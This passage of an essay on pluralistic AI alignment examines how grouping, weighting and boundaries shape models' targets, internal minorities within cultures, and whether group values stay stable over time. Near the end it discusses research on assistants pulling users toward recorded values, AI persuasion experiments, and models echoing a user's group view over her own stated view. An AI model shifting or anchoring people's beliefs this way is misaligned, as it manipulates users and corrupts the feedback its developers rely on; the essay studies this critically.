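Groups that algorithms create seldom meet these conditions. Wachter's examples include dog owners, people who scroll through a loan application at a certain speed, and tenants in the Netherlands whose insurers charged more for some combinations of flat number and letter. Such groups may be short-lived and have no name. The law offers their members little help unless membership correlates with a protected trait. The DICES clusters are spread almost evenly across demographic categories, so someone whom a developer treated worse for belonging to a cluster would struggle to show discrimination by race or sex.

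The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, whom Wachter cites, does not accept the condition of social salience. He thinks that hiring by eye colour is discrimination even though eye colour has no social importance. He also points to an American law that forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate by genetic information. People with a genetic risk of a disease were not a recognised social group when Congress protected them.

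Wachter argues that the law should cover algorithmic groups because their members also lose access to things they need for reasons they can't control. A trait can be "artificially immutable" when people can't find out what it is, get only a vague account of it, face criteria that keep changing, reveal it involuntarily, or have no concept for it. Clusters with written profiles avoid some of these problems. People can understand and dispute a description like "high tolerance for offensive language", but not a pattern of mouse movements. However, the description helps only if the developer shows it to them, and the criteria may still change with the next round of clustering.

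### Labels for auditing and clusters for prediction

One compromise is to use latent groups to predict what people want and social labels to check how a model treats them. Wu and Bodhwani come close to this, describing explicit labels as most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and latent groups as useful for capturing structure that demographics miss. Sorensen and colleagues favour profiles for prediction but would still collect demographics to test for unfairness.

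A developer might train a toxicity filter on the "tolerant" and "sensitive" clusters, then audit its errors by race. If the audit finds a gap between racial groups, the people affected can also tell from the racial labels what to complain about and which law might protect them.

Social labels can still improve predictions, as they did for political opinions and for the missing parts of the World Values Survey profiles. But an audit by social label can miss people whom a model serves badly because of what they value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found their largest gap between people who care about others and people who care about status, and a comparison of women with men, or of one ethnic group with another, might not have shown it. A developer who uses value profiles should therefore check errors by value as well as by race or gender. Neither check determines who may speak for the people in a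 cluster.

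## How group boundaries and weights change the result

After choosing a grouping rule, a developer still has to decide where to draw the boundaries between groups and how much weight to give each one. These decisions can change the model's behavior even if nobody's opinion changes.

### Weights

Wu and Bodhwani write a population's answers as a mixture of its groups' answers:

P_H(y|x) = Σ w_g P_H(y|x,g)

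P_H is again the share of people who give an answer, w_g is group g's share of the population, and the sum is over all groups.

In the invented city, 28 of the 40 residents under age 40 and 22 of the 60 older ones want to expand the car-free streets broadly. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives a total of 0.4 × 28/40 + 0.6 × 22/60 = 0.5. Grouping the same people by car ownership gives 0.3 × 27/30 + 0.7 × 23/70, which is also 0.5. With population shares as weights, the group boundaries don't change the total.

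Group boundaries change the result if every group gets the same weight, which a developer might choose so that large groups don't outweigh small ones. Support is then 53% if the developer groups residents by age and 61% if it groups them by car ownership.

The formula also requires every resident to be in exactly one group. Adding the supporters under 40 to the supporters without cars gives 55, but the city has only 50 supporters.

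Giving every group equal weight also means that splitting a group increases its members' total weight. Suppose three groups have a weight of 1/3 each, and the developer divides one of them in two. Each of the four groups now has a weight of 1/4, so the people in the divided group have 1/2 of the total weight instead of 1/3. If 90% of them support a proposal and 30% of each other group does, measured support rises from 50% to 60%. The split may be innocent, such as replacing "Asian" with "South Asian" and "East Asian". If the weights were population shares, the split would have no effect, because the two halves would divide the old weight between them.

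In *Demographic Pluralism*, equal weights worked slightly better than estimated population shares. But a model chose the groups, so it also indirectly chose the weights, which complicates one of the results in favour of demographic categories.

Wu and Bodhwani think that different weights suit different aims, and that developers should say whether they are estimating public opinion or deliberately changing the balance between groups. Weighting groups by their share of the population suits an estimate of public opinion. Equal weights can suit a tool for showing people neglected arguments, if the developer can defend the list of groups.

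Data that matches each group's share of the population doesn't guarantee a proportional result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives an example with two groups, where 51% of annotators prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. Ordinary RLHF produces a model that always gives the first reply. So does Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a model to give replies that do well in head-to-head comparisons. The paper proposes a method that represents the groups in proportion to their size.

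### Totals that hide errors

A model can match a population's overall answers exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. In the first group 80% choose option A, and in the second 20% do. A model predicts the reverse, 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its prediction for the whole population is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

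Checking each group separately would expose this error only if the developer checks the right groups. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A program accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so auditing by race and then by gender would reveal no disparity. Kearns and colleagues found similar, if less extreme, failures when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

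Kearns and colleagues check large subgroups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from a list of protected attributes, which had 18 entries in one experiment. Checking every possible subgroup wouldn't work, because there are far too many, and one of them is always the set of people the program got wrong, so any imperfect program would fail. Somebody still has to write the list of attributes, but the auditor no longer has to guess which combination of them is the problem.

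### The worst-off group

A developer can avoid choosing weights by looking only at the group that does worst. This makes the boundaries matter even more. Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies for a chatbot, and the utilities below measure how well each policy serves four people:

| Policy | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The rule is to calculate each group's average utility and pick the policy whose lowest group average is higher.

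| Groups | Lowest average under X | Lowest average under Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.5 | 0.4 | X |
| {a,b} and {c,d} | 0.5 | 0.4 | X |
| {a,c} and {b,d} | 0 | 0.4 | Y |
| Each person alone | 0 | 0.4 | Y |

Policy X does nothing for b and d. If each of them shares a group with someone X serves perfectly, the group averages still look acceptable. The rule maximises the overall average when everyone is in one group, and protects the worst-off individual when each person is a separate group. The developer's choice of boundaries therefore determines how much protection individuals get.

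In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought this rule from Amartya Sen's work on social choice to language models. They state it as maximising the lowest utility of any individual, but apply it to each group's average reward. The two versions agree only if the members of each group want much the same thing.

Their method first finds the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in small steps. At each step it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the model to increase that group's reward.

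In their larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, a single shared reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%. The reported overall accuracy, which counts the two groups equally, fell from 68.6% to 56.8%. An average weighted by group size would have been 68.9%, hiding the drop in accuracy for the smaller group.

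The language model trained for the worst-off group beat the original model 57.5% of the time when judged by the first group's tastes and 60% when judged by the second's. Ordinary training on the ten-to-one data scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But the new method seems to have had equal numbers of annotators from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on equal numbers, which scored 56% and 52%. The second group's gain is then 8 percentage points, which is still sizeable. But the experiment couldn't reveal the problem with boundaries, because the simulated annotators in each group shared the same tastes. A real group may well include people with different tastes, like a and b.

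### What later methods changed

Some later work makes the rule for combining groups adjustable. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats MaxMin-RLHF's rule as one extreme of a family of rules and lets the developer set a weight for each group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares methods of combining rewards from groups that keep their raw data private, including a method that adapts during training. *APPA* (2026) also adapts the combination during training, and reports both the average and the lowest group score. Reporting both is sensible, but the two scores are calculated from group averages. Splitting a group can therefore change the average score, and the lowest group score can leave out people like b and d.

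In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make a different criticism of the worst-off rule, which is that it ignores how much better each group could do. Suppose one group scores 0.3, the most any policy could achieve for it, while another scores 0.4 but could have scored 0.9. Only the lowest score counts under the rule, so raising the second group's score would make no difference. Their method, GLHF, compares each group's score with the best that a single fixed mix of replies could have achieved for that group. It can also give different replies to different people.

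The boundaries matter even if the developer knows all the utilities in the four-person example and can give each group its own policy. With the groups {a,b} and {c,d}, X is better on average for both groups, so b and d still get nothing. With {a,c} and {b,d}, the first group gets X and the second gets Y, so b and d get 0.4 and nobody loses. GLHF accepts overlapping groups, so a developer who isn't sure which grouping is informative can name all four groups and get the better result.

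K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of memberships, or 1,024 for ten groups, and learning each one separately would leave very little data for most of them. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that the data GLHF needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. It also grows as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks, so tiny groups still require a lot of data.

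GLHF was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. On average, the worst-off group's best fixed mix of coffees would have served it 8% better than GLHF did, and 28% better than NLHF did. Serving the four coffees in equal shares left a gap of 12%, so NLHF, which learns from everyone's preferences at once, was worse for the worst-off group than not learning at all.

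Coffee is an easy case, since nobody minds if their neighbour drinks something else. If a rule has to be the same for everyone, the developer must again choose between X and Y. The developer also has to name the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to.

### Groups too small to measure

Protecting a group requires knowing what its members want. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with minorities of different sizes. The majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before MaxMin-RLHF brought it near parity with the majority. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate to be much use.

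Combining identities produces groups far smaller than 20%. Two genders, eight age bands, three races and three education levels make 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 profiles. The offensiveness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used come from 251 annotators, or fewer than two per profile. Each text has about eight ratings, so for any one text well over 100 profiles have none. With two raters, the estimated share of a profile who find a text offensive can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Because the ratings are so sparse, Occhipinti and colleagues used at most two attributes per profile.

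The usual statistical remedy is partial pooling, which mixes a small group's average with the average of a larger population:

estimate = λ × (profile's average) + (1 − λ) × (overall average)

λ = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of people with the profile, σ² is the variance among people who share a profile, and τ² is the variance of the profiles' true averages. A profile's own average gets more weight when more people have that profile.

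Suppose 40% of all annotators call a comment offensive. Only two annotators have a certain profile, and both call it offensive. Let σ² be 0.23 and τ² be 0.01, where this value of τ² means that profiles typically differ from the overall average by about 10 percentage points. Then λ is 2/25 = 0.08, and the estimate for the profile is 0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 40%, or about 45%. If 100 annotators had the profile and 60 of them called the comment offensive, λ would be 0.81 and the estimate would be about 56%.

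This version of the method assumes that the profiles' true averages scatter around the overall average, with no reason to expect any particular profile to be far from it. That assumption is reasonable for most profiles but bad for a few important ones. For example, the comment might be a coded insult aimed at people with this profile, 90% of whom would find it offensive. The estimate of 45% would then be half the true figure, and closer to the majority's view than to theirs.

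A developer can do better by pooling ratings from people who share some attributes, so that an older black woman's ratings count together with those of other women, other black people and other older people. The simplest version assumes that the effects of race, gender and age add up, which isn't true in Kearns and colleagues' example. Race and gender each make no difference alone there, so this method would predict that the program accepts half of black women, when it accepts none. Wu and Bodhwani accept pooling if researchers state its assumptions, and they suggest testing predictions on combinations of attributes that the model hasn't seen.

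Mukherjee and colleagues use a similar idea to fix the problem they found. Their method learns a set of traits, such as brevity or cheerfulness, from everybody's choices, and uses each group's choices to learn how much that group cares about each trait. The method raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It should work well when groups care about the same things to different degrees, and much less well when a small group cares about something nobody else does.

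### Women within cultural groups

Collecting more data doesn't help people whose views are lost in their own group's average. Members who disagree with their group's dominant view, or are disadvantaged by it, are an internal minority, even if they make up half of the group.

Multiculturalists hold that a state should accommodate minority cultures instead of assimilating them, in some cases by granting them special rights as groups. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) that this aim conflicts with women's equality. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Women and Moral Diversity*, her argument is that multiculturalists look at differences between groups and overlook differences of power within them, above all in private life. Okin thought that most cultures are patriarchal and that many minorities claiming group rights are more so than the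 society around them. Rights for such a group can strengthen the men who already run it. Okin concluded that its women have no clear interest in preserving the culture as it is, and might be better off if it died out or, preferably, changed.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict. He also defends her against the charge of cultural imperialism, since many non-Western women make the same complaints about their own traditions. But he thinks multiculturalism should take priority. He doesn't believe that groups have rights over their members, but he thinks the state should let people live by their customs, even illiberal ones. According to Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, the condition is that the group lets dissenting members leave.

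How much the right to leave a group protects anyone depends on what leaving involves. A woman with little schooling and no money of her own may be legally free to leave but have nowhere to go. According to the blog post *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, Okin therefore asked for "realistic rights of exit", which require that women can actually build a life elsewhere. In a later essay, *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) accepts that the nature and role of the right depend on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person who wants to leave.

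I find a second difficulty harder to answer, but it belongs to Okin's side of the argument: many dissenters don't want to leave.

Kukathas mentions women in religious communities who campaign for reform from within. The freedom to leave may give them some bargaining power, but it doesn't give them a say.

### Who may speak for a group

A developer who wants to know what a community thinks will often ask its leaders. In a related debate about whom to consult, Okin's *Susan Okin Responds* recommends listening to a group's young women in particular. She argues that older women are less likely to want change because it is hard to question constraints that have shaped one's whole life, and because their standing comes partly from having raised children who follow the rules. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, had objected that seeking out the younger women smacks of "divide and rule".

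An invented community of 1,000 adults shows what is at stake. They are answering whether a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job:

| Members | Number | Share who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 90% |
| Women aged 30 or over | 400 | 60% |
| Women under 30 | 100 | 20% |

An elder speaking for the community would probably say yes. A representative survey would find 71% support, and giving the three rows equal weight would lower that to 57%. If the developer consulted only the young women, the answer would be no. Bhabha is right that an outsider who picks the representatives can determine the answer, but the same is true of an outsider who picks the elder.

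As in Cluj, knowing what people want doesn't give someone the authority to speak for them. Young women know best how the rule affects them, and a developer can ask them, preferably in private, without treating them as spokespersons for everyone else. A spokesperson for the whole community would need the young women's authorisation too. If the community is choosing several principles for a chatbot, a voting rule that satisfies justified representation can protect the young women when enough of them agree, without an outsider first singling them out.

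### When a dissenting member asks a chatbot

Suppose a 24-year-old woman from this community asks a chatbot whether to take a job her husband opposes. Based on her religion, the chatbot answers with her community's majority view. This answer matches the group correctly, but 80% of the women her age would disagree with it. Stating her own opinion might not help, since Fu and colleagues found that some models moved toward the views of a user's group even when the user had expressed the opposite view.

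Okin would see this as a new form of a familiar wrong. On a matter of private life, the chatbot repeats the view of the people with the most power over the user and presents it as her culture's answer.

Kukathas's argument points to a different test, which is whether a user can get away from an answer based on her group. Leaving a group that a chatbot has put her in is usually much easier than leaving a family, because she can change a setting or use another product. But she has to know that the chatbot has put her in a group, and a developer who infers her religion without telling her keeps her from opting out. If her employer or a religious school runs the chatbot and controls the settings, she may not be able to leave the group without losing her job or her place at the school.

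She may also want advice on fasting or holidays that fits her religion. She shouldn't have to give that up to get a different answer about work, so the developer should let her drop the label for a single question.

A better reply would tell her that most people in her community hold one view and that many members, including most women her age, hold another. Scores for matching a group's distribution of answers don't reliably reward including the less common view. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, the members of a group choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it never gives the answer that 10% of the members chose.

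To do better, developers need to know which views a group's members consider reasonable, including views those members don't share. Wu and Bodhwani propose building a benchmark by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting the positions people take, and recording which ones each group's members endorse or think defensible. The benchmark should sample enough young women to report their answers separately. Otherwise, the chatbot will mention only those of young women's views that the majority considers reasonable.

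## Whether a group's values stay the same

Suppose a developer surveys the young women in that community and trains a model on their answers. A few years later, some of them will have turned 30 and left the group, girls will have grown up and joined it, and some members will have changed their minds. Any estimate of P_H(y|x,g) describes a group at one time, so the developer eventually has to decide whether it still holds.

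### Four sources of change

In an invented group of 100 people, 60 favour a policy. Some years later, a survey of the group finds 75% support. Any of these events would explain the rise:

| Event | Support afterwards |
|---|---|
| 15 of the 40 opponents change their minds | (60 + 15)/100 = 75% |
| 30 older members die, 10 of them supporters, and 30 young people join, 25 of them supporters | (60 − 10 + 25)/100 = 75% |
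| 20 opponents stop identifying with the group | 60/80 = 75% |

People change their minds only in the first row. When opponents leave, support rises only because the group's membership has changed. The 20 people who left still oppose the policy and may well use the same chatbot. If they join a rival group of 100, in which 30 people favour the policy, support there falls from 30% to 25%. The gap between the two groups then grows from 30 percentage points to 50, and a researcher could easily report that both were becoming more extreme.

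The fourth source of change is in the answers, because people often answer the same question differently when someone asks it again.

A researcher can separate these explanations by interviewing the same people again, including those who have left the group, but not by surveying a fresh sample each time. If departures explain the whole rise, the original 100 people will still be 60% in favour.

### What repeated interviews show

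Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey data from Americans interviewed three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views, each new answer becomes the starting point for the next, so their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If people have settled views and their answers only fluctuate around them, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

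One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the excess, about 18 people, as evidence of lasting change. The number who changed for good is probably about twice that, 37 people, which is still only 1.6% of the sample. All 37 would have kept the new answer, along with half of the other 220, which makes 147.

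For most of the 183 questions they examined, Kiley and Vaisey estimate that fewer than 1% of people changed their answers lastingly, and no more than 5% did on any question. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 questions. Young adults changed more on some subjects, and lasting changes in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after age 30. Older people changed more on a few questions, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because the issue had begun to affect them.

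Of the political questions, the one about party had the most lasting change in people's answers, at every age. Kiley and Vaisey think people change their party to match their ideology. Some people also change their ethnic or religious label to match their politics, so a developer who groups people by party or religion should expect a group's values to shift partly because its membership changes.

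These results cover only four years, and the method can't detect a shift that moves everybody's answer equally, which is the kind that matters most for a group's average. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years. For 297 of 428 questions, the best-fitting model was one in which each person drifts slowly in their own direction. The drift was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If everybody drifted by that much in the same direction, a group split 50–50 would be split about 53–47 a decade later.

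Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, think the two sides mostly agree and have been arguing over whether people change instead of how much. They analysed 609 questions from seven panel surveys in five countries. After they set aside random fluctuation, change within people during the panel accounted for less than 10% of the remaining variation on average, and differences that existed when the panel began accounted for the rest. Their method counts a change of mind that lasts some years and then reverses as fluctuation, so it misses some real change. American college graduates showed less lasting change than other Americans on more than 80% of the questions compared, so an alignment target based on graduates' answers may stay accurate for slightly longer.

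### A value that moved and one that did not

King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) gives World Values Survey results for Britain from 1981 to 2022. The share of people who called homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% to 66% over that period, doubling between 2009 and 2022. The share who called dodging a fare on public transport justifiable was 2% in 1981 and barely changed, and views on bribery barely changed either.

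Many people must have changed their minds about homosexuality. Generational replacement alone would have left each generation's figure flat, but the figure rose from 7% to 44% among people born before the end of the Second World War. Some of this may reflect which members of that generation lived until 2022, though that could hardly explain a rise of 37 points.

This can be reconciled with the panel evidence. If 1% of people make a lasting change in their views every two years, always in the same direction, support rises by 20 points in 40 years. Gay rights were also an exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data, since all six questions on the subject showed lasting change. American opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a long way, but they found that most of that change came from younger generations replacing older ones.

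If a developer had trained a model on older Americans' views in 2006, its answers on marijuana would probably still match the same people's views years later, even as they matched the country's less well. But its answers on gay marriage would have stopped matching the views of many of those people.

A developer can roughly forecast how a group's values will change on issues where its generations still disagree. In 2022, 67% of Generation Z in Britain called casual sex justifiable, compared with 12% of the pre-war generation. Unless younger people change their minds, the share of Britons who agree will keep rising as older people die.

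### Answers that change on retest

Alignment researchers seldom ask annotators to rate the same replies twice, so the closest evidence comes from surveys. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people to choose between two options, such as two candidates described by a list of traits, and repeated the question a few questions later in the same survey. This resembles an annotator's choice between two chatbot replies. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. Few people probably noticed the repetition, since none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with this design mentioned it.

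Two different populations would produce this 23%. Everybody might have a view but give the opposite answer 13% of the time, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.23. Or 54% might always give the same answer while the other 46% pick one of the two answers at random each time, so that half of them give a different answer the second time.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that the public's answers to policy questions are closer to coin tosses than to fixed views. On a typical question, about 65% of Americans took the same side when interviewed again two years later, and 50% would have done so by chance. If everyone either has a fixed view or answers at random, then about 70% answered at random. Converse also noticed that people's third answers could be predicted as well from their first answers as from their second, so few people can have been gradually changing their minds. On the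 most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the public had a real opinion.

The main reply is that people's answers change because the questions measure their values poorly. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy, and found that the apparent instability was largely measurement error. Averaging reduces this error. If a person gives their usual answer 87% of the time, the majority of five such answers will match their usual leaning 98% of the time. *Static stability and evolving constraint* also found surprisingly stable preferences in American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, including among less politically sophisticated people.

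Jenke and King don't think either explanation is enough. When they reworded four survey questions to meet current best practice, people's answers did not become more consistent. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions, even when they have real preferences.

I find the reply based on averaging convincing about general leanings and much less so about particular questions.

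Someone can consistently lean left on the economy and still have no opinion on who should build power stations. This is a reason to align models to values rather than to annotators' individual choices.

Retest noise also distorts group averages. Suppose 90% of a group hold a view, and each member misreports their own view 13% of the time. Measured support will then be 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13, or about 80%. If a later survey has fewer of these errors, support will seem to rise although nobody's view has changed. In a group of 100, the same noise typically moves measured support by about five points between surveys, even if every member answers both.

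A developer can estimate the noise by asking some annotators the same question twice, and correct for it. But the correction assumes that everyone has a view. If Converse was right that some people have no opinion on the question, the correction attributes one to them anyway.

### Fixing the target at a date

Developers often fix the target values at one point in time without deciding to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that ordinary training on human feedback uses preferences from the time of data collection, and that the model does not follow later changes by itself.

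There is a good case for deliberately aligning a model to a group's values as they stood on a fixed date. Anyone can test a model against a published, dated target, and nobody can quietly change the target to suit themselves. Many values also change little, so a model that had learned what Britons thought of bribery in 1981 would still be about right. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that keeping to earlier preferences could protect people from a harmful shift, such as one that erodes human rights.

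The main problem is that the model stays aligned to values the group no longer holds. British acceptance of homosexuality was half as high in 2009 as in 2022, so a model aligned to the 2009 values would have been out of date by 2022. The model might even slow the change, if people's values move toward those of the assistant they use every day.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, explored this possibility in July 2026 with a mathematical model. Each person has values V, and a personal assistant keeps a record M of them. E stands for the values that would suit current conditions. In the simplest version, which leaves out other people's influence, the values change like this:

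change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person toward its record, w is how fast the person adapts to current conditions, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

The lag is v/w without the assistant's pull. It is twice that if α and λ are equal, and six times that if α is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. If the assistant never updates, λ is zero and the lag keeps growing.

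The person may not notice that a stronger pull (a higher α) makes them fall further behind, because the gap between them and the assistant still settles at v/λ and the assistant seems no less like them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In a further version, institutions also follow what people value, so anchoring people to the past slows the institutions too.

All of this assumes that assistants pull people toward their recorded values, and the paper doesn't estimate α from data. It also assumes that keeping up with E is good for people, which would be false in a society that was becoming crueller. The simulated population has no births or deaths. If adults change as little as the panels suggest, that leaves out much of how a society's values change, and an assistant's influence on the young may matter more than its influence on everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge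 the last two limits and apply their results only to periods shorter than a generation.

### Updating on a schedule

A developer can instead repeat the survey every year or two and retrain the model. Of the three approaches, only this one could have kept up with British opinion on homosexuality as it changed, and it doesn't require a theory of why people changed. In the equations above, a larger λ shortens the lag.

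But the latest survey may reflect a temporary change. The share of Britons who think most people can be trusted has recovered since the late 1990s, according to King's College London's *UK public among most trusting in world, study finds*. A developer who updated a model at the low point could not have known that trust would recover.

Averaging over several surveys reduces the effect of temporary changes. Suppose the new target is 80% of the old target plus 20% of the latest result. If support jumps from 60% to 75% in one survey and then falls back, the target rises only to 63% before it starts to fall. If the jump is permanent, the target takes five updates to reach 70%. Giving the latest result more weight makes the target respond faster to lasting changes, but also makes it respond more to temporary ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make a system oscillate.

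They also propose an assistant that reduces its influence on people who are far from E and restores it once they have caught up. This works in the simulation, where E is a known number. In practice a developer would have to guess which values suit current conditions, and that guess would be a value judgement.

An updated target can also reflect a composition effect, which is a change in who belongs to the group rather than in what people think. When 20 opponents leave the invented group, the new target of 75% is accurate for the remaining members. But a chatbot that infers membership from people's names or religion may still treat those 20 as members, and would then give them answers even further from their own views. To avoid this, a developer should ask people which group they belong to each time it surveys their views.

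### Following the group's own procedure

The third option is to name the body or process through which a group revises its values and to follow the resulting decisions. This might be a parliament, a religious synod, a tribal council or a regular public consultation. The model's target then changes when the group decides to change it.

When members debate changes to the group's values, temporary swings have less effect than they do in a survey, because anyone who wants a change has to argue for it and others can oppose it. Debate also leaves the decision with the group instead of the developer.

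The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues discuss, holds that a person whose values change over time should give some weight to the values of their past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from someone's history gives their future self no weight. A survey of a group also gives no weight to the group's future values, but people in a debate can argue about what the group ought to value in future.

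The main difficulty is that most reference groups have no such procedure. If a developer sets up a consultation for one, the developer chooses who takes part and which questions they discuss.

Even when a group has an established procedure for deciding its values, the official position can lag behind what members believe. The Catholic Church still forbids artificial contraception, although most American Catholics see nothing wrong with it. A model that follows the Church's procedure will state the Church's teaching correctly but misdescribe what most of those Catholics believe. In the invented community, a council of elders could keep the rule about a wife's job long after most members had stopped believing in it. A developer who follows a group's procedure should keep surveying its members, and the model should tell users when the official position and the members' views differ.

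### When the model changes the group

A weakness of both updated and procedural targets is that the model may influence the judgements it later learns from. Suppose 60% of a group favour a policy, and a chatbot tells members who ask that most of their group are in favour. If 5% of the remaining opponents switch sides between one survey and the next, support will reach 76% ten surveys later. No one has been given a reason to favour the policy, but the developer's data will look like a genuine change of mind. The figure also rises if opponents conclude that they don't belong and leave. Hacking described the same process for psychiatric labels and called it the looping effect.

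Aligning an AI to a fixed target keeps it from learning from its own influence, but the AI can still change people. In one version of Tomašev and colleagues' model, all the assistants have the same fixed set of values, in addition to what they learn from each user. Two groups start at +1 and −1 on a scale and have no contact with each other. If the pull toward a fixed point midway between them is as strong as people's own learning, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as they started. A chatbot that gives every member of a group the same majority view might similarly reduce the differences within that group.

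There is good experimental evidence that AI can shift individuals' opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model changed their views on policy issues. In a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was debating. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

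These experiments don't show that a model can change a group's values. In all three, people saw suggestions or arguments about an issue, but the researchers didn't test what happens when a chatbot tells people what their own group thinks. They also didn't follow a whole group to see whether its members influenced one another or left. If a chatbot pushes different members in different directions, the group's average may not change.

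The conspiracy experiment could even support the opposite conclusion, since it shows that an AI can talk people out of a belief that others around them may share. Two months is also a short time, given Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most changes in people's answers over two years did not last. Jenke and King add that deliberate attempts to change people's preferences usually fail. But those attempts rarely involved a patient, well-informed adviser that people consult every day, and the AI models in these experiments are now obsolete.

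A direct test would randomly assign members of a group to two versions of a chatbot. One version would give the arguments on an issue, and the other would give the same arguments and also say what most of the group believes. Researchers would then interview everyone again after a year or two, including people who no longer identified with the group. If the added statement makes a difference, developers will need to keep collecting judgements from members who haven't seen that statement, or they won't know what the group would have believed without the model.
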